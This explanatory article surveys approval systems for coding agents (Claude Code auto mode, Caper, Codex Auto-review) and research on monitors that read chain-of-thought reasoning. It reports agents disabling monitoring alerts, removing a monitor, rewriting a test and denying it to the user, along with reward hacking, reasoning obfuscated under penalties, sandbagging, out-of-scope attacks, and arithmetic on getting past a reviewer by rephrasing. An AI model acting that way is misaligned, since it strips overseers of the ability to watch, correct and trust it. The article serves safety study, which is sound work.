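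In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a different weakness, that a command may not reveal what it does. If a user asks for a fresh build, the agent may run "make clean", which runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under "clean". In one project it may delete temporary files, and in another the source code and its history. An approver that judges only the command can't tell these cases apart.

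One evaluation ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program with its own rules and two-stage prompt, but used other companies' models as the agent and the classifier. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the design than about Anthropic's models. On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of risky development requests, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step.

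Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and what connections it attempted. A second model then gets a short report of these effects. If the model approves, the changes stand. If it doesn't, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. When Wu and colleagues put Caper in place of the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm on the hidden-harm tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER the drop was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

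They also paired each hidden-harm task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. In their own agent framework, an approver that saw only the command blocked 52.0% of the safe versions, and harm occurred in 44.1% of the dangerous ones. When the approver read the whole dialogue, it blocked 61.8% of the safe versions, and harm fell to 17.6%. The extra text made it more likely to block commands but did not help it tell safe ones from dangerous ones. When it also read a report of the command's effects, it blocked 1.0% of the safe versions, and harm fell to 7.8%.

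The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims that one of his attacks gets past auto mode 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI security. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's prompt-injection results.

A malicious program could detect Caper's container and do nothing harmful until it runs somewhere else. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it has to switch off the network during the trial run. The command to delete branches from a server would therefore fail, and the report would show an attempted connection but not the branches the command would have deleted.

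## A reviewer at the sandbox boundary: Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends only a small share of its actions to a reviewer, because the operating system confines the agent first. On a user's own machine, Codex runs in a *sandbox*, which limits what its commands can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can typically reach only the current workspace, and network access is off by default. Codex can edit files and run programs within these limits without asking, but it must request permission to go beyond them.

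Until April 2026, a person had to answer each request unless they used Full Access mode, which removes both the sandbox and the requests. That month OpenAI released Auto-review, which passes the requests to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approval fatigue that led Anthropic to build auto mode. It also reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", and that one user had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent with no restrictions.

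The sandbox limits what a command can do, whatever the command looks like. If the "make clean" command from the earlier example tried to delete files elsewhere on the computer, the operating system would block it, even if nobody had read the Makefile. This is why OpenAI can leave actions inside the boundary unreviewed. But the boundary protects only what is outside it, so the same command could destroy uncommitted work in the workspace without being reviewed.

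Codex requests a review when a command needs wider permissions, a network connection is blocked, or an edit would fall outside the permitted folders. Some calls to connected apps and the first visit to a new website also trigger a review. The agent in the earlier example was told to "clean up old branches". Deleting branches from a shared server needs the network, so with the default settings Codex would have to ask first.

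The reviewer sees fewer of the agent's actions when the sandbox boundary is wider. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own set-up, in which staff cannot turn the sandbox off but the agent may write anywhere in a folder of development projects. This avoids many review requests, but it also lets an agent working on one project change another without review.

### What the reviewer reads

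The reviewer is also a Codex agent. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript typically contains the user's messages, the updates that the agent under review has shown the user, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It omits that agent's hidden reasoning.

For the branch request, the reviewer could read the list of branches the server returned, which Claude Code's classifier cannot see. The reviewer could also read a remark to the user that all of them were abandoned. The list lets it check the agent's choice against evidence, but the extra text also exposes it to persuasion and prompt injection, the risks that led Anthropic to withhold most of that text. OpenAI instead tells the reviewer to treat the transcript as untrusted evidence and ignore any instructions in it. OpenAI has not reported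 testing its reviewer with and without the extra text, so it's hard to say which approach works better.

Long transcripts don't fit in the reviewer's context. The first version of the reviewer, added under the internal name Guardian in a code change called *Add guardian approval MVP*, sent only recent history and cut long entries, marking each cut. OpenAI is still adjusting this. A change in Codex 0.170.0, which Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates to 18 November, reserves part of the reviewer's context for the results of certain commands.

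The reviewer can also run read-only checks, such as opening a script before approving it, but OpenAI says it rarely does. This is a weakness because a command's text may not reveal its effects, and the operating system no longer enforces the sandbox's limits on a command approved to run outside it.

At the end of April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted, so OpenAI presumably chose this setup to save time and money. It is unclear which model the reviewer uses now. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a change on 16 April replaced the name "gpt-5.4" in the reviewer's code with "codex-auto-review", and the documentation doesn't specify which model that name refers to. OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex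 on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT, according to the Serbian edition of its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026). The reviewer has therefore probably moved to another model, but OpenAI could have kept GPT-5.4 running for it.

### What happens after a denial

The reviewer looks for four main dangers: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords or login tokens, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and causing damage that may be irreversible. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Companies and individual users can change the policy, but a company's rules take precedence.

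When the reviewer denies a request, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result by another route unless that route is substantially safer. Otherwise, the agent must stop and ask. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the *turn*, the work it is doing in response to one message. After repeated denials, Claude Code instead goes back to asking the user about each action.

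Trębacz and colleagues stop the run in this way partly to keep the agent from gaming the reviewer. Some arithmetic shows why a limit matters. Suppose the reviewer catches a dangerous request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. An agent that rephrases the same request has a 27% chance of getting it through within three attempts. Any approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixed in harmless requests could make ten attempts, and its chance would rise to 65%. (Repeated judgements by one model aren't independent, so the real figures could be much lower or higher.)

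A user can overrule a denial by choosing the action from a list of recent denials. This permits one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and sees the user's approval, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Ten thousand actions

OpenAI illustrates the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. For the other 720, the agent asked to cross the boundary, and each request would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

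So 720 interruptions became three, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI says the typical reduction is roughly 200-fold and warns that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

The snapshot shows how little the reviewer disturbs people, but nobody labelled the actions as safe or dangerous, so it can't be used to measure how much harm the reviewer prevents. The seven denials might all have been correct or all mistaken, and the 713 approvals might include dangerous commands.

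### The evaluation of April 2026

To measure safety, the team used synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's ordinary traffic.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval of real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% |
| Approval of all actions, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Recall on synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Recall on synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |
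| Recall on the hard cases in MonitoringBench, a test for monitors | 96.1% |

A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on the first two measures. The 99.93% figure is even less informative than the 99.1%, since its approvals include the 9,280 actions that the reviewer never saw. Moving more work into the sandbox would raise the 99.93% figure without any change in the reviewer.

The 99.1% figure gives a rough estimate of false alarms. The team calculated it on requests from March that users had approved, so the reviewer would have denied about 0.9% of those. A few of these denials may have been right, because users approve some dangerous commands too. If we treat 0.9% as the false-positive rate and suppose that one request in 720 is dangerous, the reviewer would deny about 6.5 harmless requests and 0.9 dangerous ones per 720. That total is close to the seven denials in the snapshot,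 but only about 12% of the denials in this estimate would be right.

Recall, the share of attacks the reviewer catches, is the better guide to safety. The 99.3% recall for prompt injection covers attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly let these cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the cases shouldn't have counted as dangerous, but excluding both categories entirely makes the main figure look better than correcting individual cases would.

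The MonitoringBench figure uses an easier standard. The reviewer succeeds if it would reject any action in a trajectory, so rejecting a harmless step counts the same as rejecting the harmful one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for harmless trajectories under the same rule.

The 90.3% for overeager actions isn't comparable to the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI used synthetic cases. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases there were.

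### Why a separate agent decides

Developers train the main agent to finish tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Keeping that decision in a separate model call also lets OpenAI test and improve the approval policy without changing the agent that writes the code.

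This is a good argument for separating the roles, but both are Codex agents, so they may miss the same problems, just as the Codex code writer and code reviewer may.

OpenAI says that Auto-review guarantees nothing. Human and automated attackers have misled it into approving commands. It is also not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intent, since such a model could write a request that looks innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI says that stopping such a model requires other methods, including monitoring its chain of thought.

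### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026 a testing company, Trajectory Labs, compared Auto-review with Claude Code's auto mode in a study that Anthropic commissioned. The company wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered planted instructions while using tools or a browser, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

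| Agent | With auto mode or Auto-review | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The difference between the products in the first column comes mostly from the models, at least on these attacks. No attack succeeded in 720 attempts on each Claude model with auto mode, while 42 succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with all permission checks off. Attacks then succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

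The test is more informative about Auto-review. The number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell by about 70%, from 137 in Full Access mode to 42 with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for some of this reduction, because Full Access mode removes both the sandbox and Auto-review.

That reduction is still much smaller than OpenAI's evaluation suggests. If Auto-review had stopped 99.3% of the attacks that worked in Full Access mode, only about one would have succeeded. The attacks differed from OpenAI's, and some probably never reached the reviewer. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, and Codex sends calls to such tools for review only if their labels or the user's settings require approval. Anthropic reports that the OpenAI models did worse on browser tasks, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 42 attacks the reviewer approved.

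Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which should, if anything, have made them more effective against other Claude models. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. It also tested without the protections in each company's browser extension, so the results may not match what users of those extensions experience.

The Codex result is also out of date. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results were published in August, and that the new version could change them. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) describes a Codex release on 5 August that made Auto-review's defaults safer for models with strong cybersecurity skills.

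### Protecting the monitors

OpenAI changed the reviewer again after two incidents in October 2026, in which its coding agents weakened the systems that watch them for misconduct. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, and told it not to post messages. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. It then reversed that decision and had a subagent delete the list of people who received the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was alerted.

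Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving code. It also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened, but no system stopped either run automatically.

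OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal Codex work and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. It has now given the reviewer specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable this monitoring. Whether these instructions would have prevented the October incidents depends on where the changes took place. An agent can edit a monitor's settings in a workspace file without crossing the sandbox boundary, in which case the reviewer gets no request to judge. OpenAI's second planned measure avoids this gap because it would automatically shut down any workload that lacks the required monitoring.

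In both incidents, before acting, the agent had reasoned about whether the monitor should stay on. Auto-review doesn't read that reasoning, so it would have had to detect the problem from the visible messages and code changes alone.

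## Monitors that read the agent's reasoning: the chain-of-thought experiments

Claude Code's classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning either, and it did worse when it also read the agent's prose and tool results. Experiments with monitors that read the chain of thought began well before Auto-review or auto mode, and in the first large one, the monitor did better when it also read the agent's reasoning.

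### A weaker model reads a stronger one's reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model. The model worked as a coding agent that had to add a feature to an existing program, and it earned a reward when all the tests passed. An agent trained this way can also earn the reward by getting around the tests, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

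Two tricks spread to nearly every task. The agent either ended the program before all the tests had run or made the testing software skip them. Both tricks leave recognisable text in the code, so once the researchers knew about them, they could find them with a simple text search. They used the search results to grade the monitors.

The monitor was GPT-4o, which was weaker at programming than the agent and was prompted to look for signs of cheating. One version read the agent's tool calls and final output, and the other also read the agent's chain of thought.

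| What the monitor read | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both tricks | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it missed 5% of the cheating, down from 40%. Its precision dropped slightly, but this means little because the answer key covered only these two tricks, so a flag for any other kind of cheating counted as a mistake.

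The monitor could do this despite being weak at programming because the agent often stated its plan. In one task the agent wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the result by making a checking function always return true. Reading that statement is enough to detect the cheating, whereas detecting it from the code requires understanding the program. Even the weaker GPT-4o-mini caught some of the cheating. The GPT-4o monitor also found tricks that worked only on particular tasks, such as reading the expected answers out of the test files, and it noticed the test-skipping trick before the researchers did.

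The 95% recall slightly overstates how well the monitor worked, because the team could measure recall only on tricks it knew about, and the monitor that read the reasoning had helped discover one of the two. Both the monitor and the team could have missed a trick that the agent never wrote about. The scores are also dated, since the tricks were crude and both models are far behind current ones.

### Penalising the agent for what it writes

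Baker and colleagues tried using a monitor's verdicts on cheating to train a less advanced agent on similar coding tasks. They told the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. A run counted as cheating if all the tests passed but at least one failed after the team undid the agent's changes to the tests. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought, because the team wanted to study the reasoning in isolation.

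An agent rewarded only for passing the tests cheated more and more as training went on. Its reasoning described the cheating openly, and by the middle of training the monitor caught nearly every case. A second agent was trained to earn the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. Its reasoning now read like ordinary planning and did not mention the cheating.

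The experiment shows that a penalty on bad reasoning can remove admissions of cheating more thoroughly than the cheating itself. Without the separate test for cheating, the researchers would have seen only that the agent passed more tests and the monitor didn't flag it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheating could succeed only because the monitor didn't look at the actions, so the experiment doesn't show that training defeats a monitor that reads the whole trajectory.

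The team also used the monitor as a filter. The agent wrote up to 32 solutions to a task, and the system kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent that had been under pressure again did better than the agent trained only on the tests, with more honest solutions and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that cheated began to climb for the agent under pressure, while it stayed low for the other. Filtering also had a drawback. By mid-training, the agent trained only on the tests, which cheated openly, often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

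This complicates the case for process supervision, which rewards a model's steps as well as its answers. DeepSeek's verifier rewards proofs whose steps are sound, but a proof is the output the model is meant to produce. A chain of thought is useful to a monitor partly because nobody has trained it to look good. Baker and colleagues recommend against training it directly and accept a *monitorability tax*, meaning slightly worse performance or higher running costs in exchange for reasoning a monitor can still use.

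Weaker forms of the same pressure are harder to avoid. A penalty for long reasoning saves money but may push some of the thinking out of the text. OpenAI's own use of the monitor may also have had a slight effect. The team repaired the training tasks where the monitor had found a trick, but training could still reward any tricks it had missed. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect.

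### When the text is evidence

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down something incriminating. The first is necessity, since a transformer has to write out part of its reasoning when a task is hard enough. The second is propensity, since a model may tend to write out its thoughts even on an easy task, though this tendency could change.

The cheating in the reward experiment needed almost no reasoning. An agent can overwrite a test without planning it in words, so the earlier admissions came from a tendency to write out its plans, and training removed them. Baker and colleagues point out that the more elaborate tricks OpenAI's main model had used might have been harder to carry out without written reasoning, but they didn't test this.

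The distinction also affects what a monitor can conclude from a clean record. If an agent writes that it will skip the tests, that is evidence whether or not it needed to write it. If it writes nothing suspicious, that is reassuring only to the extent that an agent doing wrong would have written something. Suppose that 1% of runs contain a violation, and that agents mention it in 95% of those runs and never otherwise. A run with no mention has about a 0.05% chance of containing a violation. If agents mention violations only 25% of the time, the chance is about 0.75%, only slightly below the 1% rate across all runs.

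The 25% figure comes from a real test of a different kind. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reports that in April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers and left out the hint.

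A model can follow a hint without a long chain of steps, so only propensity could have led it to admit using one. The reasoning text is most likely to be mere justification here, because the model can settle on an answer without it and then write any reason at all. An agent carrying out a plan to break into a network over several hours, however, has to keep track of what it has found and what to try next. Its notes would be hard to replace with a cover story without losing information it needs.

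Monitors also can't fully rely on an agent's need to write out its reasoning. Even on a hard task, the incriminating part may not appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require much reasoning, especially once people routinely give agents the authority to take high-stakes actions. For example, an agent that already has the ability to delete a database can do so without a plan.

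Written reasoning can still be useful to a monitor when it doesn't mention a hint. A July 2026 study by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, described in Exame, found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of honesty in reasoning. A monitor that looks only for explicit mentions of the hint would miss these signs of its influence.

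### Measuring monitorability

Researchers need a measure to track all this from one model to the next. An older candidate is *faithfulness*, the degree to which the text reflects the computation behind an answer, but nobody can observe the full computation to compare the text with it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a monitor doesn't need complete faithfulness. If a model multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. The monitor only needs to predict something about the model's behaviour. It can fail because the information isn't in the text or because it can't understand the text.

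OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, describes 13 evaluations built on this idea, covering 24 settings. They fall into three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change altered the model's behaviour.
- *Process* tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took.
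- *Outcome-property* tests use behaviour that the researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor can detect it.

The score, *g-mean²*, is the square of the geometric mean of two rates: the monitor's recall and the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. In other words,

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it is suitable for comparing models but not for predicting how useful the alarms will be. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81, but if one case in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be right.

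Intervention tests need one more step, because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the hint. If p₁ is the share of runs with the target behaviour when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent, the total effect is

TE = p₁ − p₀

Suppose a model chooses option C in 20% of runs without the hint and 60% with it (invented figures). The effect is 40 percentage points, so the hint accounts for two-thirds of the C answers in runs that include it (TE / p₁ = 0.4 / 0.6). The score takes this ratio into account because the monitor can't be expected to trace the remaining third to the hint.

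Each rate came from just 30 runs. If a hint has no effect and the model chooses C half the time with or without it, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points. OpenAI at first kept every test item with a positive measured effect, including many where the effect was only chance, and then penalized the monitor for not finding an influence that didn't exist.

Guan and colleagues now keep an item only if the effect in the first 60% of runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and they compute the score from the other 40%. Selecting and scoring on the same runs would have favoured items whose effects looked large by chance. With 18 runs of each version and rates near 50%, an item qualifies only if the hint shifts the answers by roughly 30 percentage points. The rule therefore excludes most slight influences, which may leave fainter traces in the text.

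The correction changed one worrying result. On a test of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so there was little left to detect. With the new filter, too few items qualify after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score. The test therefore provides no evidence of a decline, but it can't rule one out.

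A less expensive approach is to have a language model grade the text itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes grading the text on legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains what a reader would need to reach the same answer). These roughly match the two ways monitoring can fail. But a polished false justification could get good grades on both, and only a test with a known answer would expose it.

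### Longer reasoning, more training, larger models

In OpenAI's December 2025 results, monitors that read the reasoning did better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, usually by a wide margin. Most of the models tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. One clear exception was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. This fits the account by Korbak and colleagues, since a model has little need to write out a plan before agreeing with someone.

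Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Longer reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, and the model may also have done more of its thinking in words. Monitors also did better when they thought for longer. In OpenAI's tests on o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, monitors that could read the chain of thought improved faster with extra thinking than those that saw only actions and answers.

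Reinforcement learning harmed monitorability less than many had feared. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then stayed roughly level. These are only two runs, and OpenAI warns that much larger ones might have a different effect. The result doesn't contradict the reward experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which the monitor's verdict was part of the reward. OpenAI says it avoids putting such direct pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

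Larger models were harder to monitor. A larger network does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining computation and compared them at equal ability on mathematics, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length could often come close to the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model therefore means accepting slightly less ability and much more text, a trade-off called the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

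To give the monitor more text, the researchers also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way or done something sketchy. This generally made detection easier, especially when the original reasoning was short. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. Follow-up questions need extra computation only for the runs that someone wants to inspect.

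These experiments are the best evidence for having monitors read an agent's reasoning, but OpenAI ran them, mostly on its own models. It also included three older models from other developers whose full reasoning was available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model.

### A monitor that missed more with the reasoning in view

The clearest result on the other side comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Exame reports that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of simulated security tasks in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it read only the log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

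According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for the newer model doesn't include the number of records in this comparison or the reason the monitor got worse. If both percentages describe the same records, each judged once, there must have been at least 37, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51% after rounding. At 37 records, the monitor would have missed 7 violations without the reasoning and 19 with it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, unless many of the records came from near-copies of the same scenario.

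A more serious gap is that Exame gives no false-positive rate. A monitor that becomes more lenient misses more violations but also raises fewer false alarms. The monitor of GPT-6 Astra may have lost its ability to tell good runs from bad ones, or it may only have required stronger evidence before flagging a run. Either would be bad for safety, but the second would be much easier to fix, for instance with a stricter prompt.

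AISI points to correlated failures, because the monitor and agent came from the same model family and may share blind spots, as Goel and colleagues found for models that judge similar models. But the same monitor judged both versions of the records, so a blind spot for certain actions would have hidden them in both and can't by itself explain the rise from 19% to 51%. Correlated failures could explain the rise if the monitor is unusually ready to accept arguments like those it would write itself. Length is another possible cause, because a revealing command can be easy to miss in a long chain of thought.

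A monitor from another company would have been a useful comparison, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

This result doesn't refute the 2025 experiment, in which adding the agent's reasoning to the action log cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%. The agent in that experiment wrote openly about its cheating, and the weak monitor couldn't read the code well enough to rely on the action log alone. GPT-6.2 Astra could already find 81% of the violations from the actions, so adding the reasoning could help it less and hurt it more. OpenAI's own tests also show that GPT-6 Astra writes less that incriminates it.

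*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News article, reports on research that points to a related weakness. When an agent's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, monitoring can fail if that reasoning looks innocent, because the monitor has little other evidence. In AISI's test, by contrast, the actions held plenty of evidence, but the added text apparently led the monitor to discount it.

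A developer could address this by having one monitor judge the actions without the reasoning, having another read everything, and raising an alarm if either objects. The reasoning could then trigger extra alarms but could not prevent one that the first monitor would raise. On AISI's figures, the pair would miss at most 19% of the violations, and fewer if the second monitor caught any that the first had missed. However, the pair would produce the false alarms of both monitors, and nobody has published the false-alarm rate for this test.

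AISI still uses reasoning as evidence. To study cheating in evaluations, it built a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought, so a monitor that searched only for admissions would have missed many of these cases. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it, and an action log would not have shown that reasoning.

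### Can a model control what it writes?

A model would need some control over its reasoning to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little such control. The test, CoT-Control, takes problems from established benchmarks and adds an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. It has more than 13,000 such tasks, and a model's score is the share in which its reasoning follows the instruction.

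The scores of 13 reasoning models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned longer. The score of a small open model fell by more than a factor of ten while it was being trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics.

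Writing in lowercase is different from hiding a plan. OpenAI presents the test as a stand-in because an ideal one would need a model that has bad aims of its own and tries to conceal them. The test could overstate or understate a model's ability to hide a plan, since models control some features of their text better than others. OpenAI planned to treat the score as an early warning and report it for each new model.

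The warning came within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the scores from the GPT-6 Astra system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Obeyed the instruction about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Monitorability fell as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Financial Express reports that in some successful simulated attacks the model wrote no reasoning at all. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled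 for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". The decrease appeared at most output lengths even when the monitor had the full context, so reading the actions alongside the reasoning didn't make up for the loss.

OpenAI gives two reasons not to be alarmed. The findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, which few users would do. The researchers also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This second reason repeats the argument from necessity, and it is reassuring only while dangerous tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, they can do harder tasks without writing.

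OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of flags would also fall if monitors now caught a smaller share of what Astra does wrong. Most of the drop may still reflect better behaviour, since Astra did well in other tests too. In a note added on 9 September to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the results together with the limits of monitoring.

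In another AISI test, however, Astra's reasoning was informative. The model attacked simulated targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, and AISI found that it had often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning before exceeding them. A monitor that saw only the actions could tell that Astra had attacked the wrong target, but not whether Astra knew the target was out of scope.

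### Why reasoning is getting harder to monitor

According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI said that monitorability falls because ability rises. It ruled out direct pressure on the reasoning and changes to the network's design, including *recurrent depth*, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes a word. The commentary doubts this explanation because OpenAI didn't consider the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought. It adds that OpenAI's explanation, if true, is more alarming than a design change would be, since a developer can reverse a design choice but won't readily give up ability.

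Recurrent depth would be a plausible cause of unwritten reasoning, because it lets information return to earlier layers without passing through the text. A network with that route can complete longer chains of steps without writing them out.

On 10 November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of the causes. It uses two proxies for monitorability. *No-CoT capability* is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. This bears on necessity, because a model that can solve a problem this way doesn't need to write its reasoning down. *Controllability* is how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, as in the March test. This bears on propensity, because a model with more control over its reasoning could more easily leave something out.

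Better pretraining and some changes to the network's design raised no-CoT capability. The study measures pretraining quality by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as developers build more intelligent systems.

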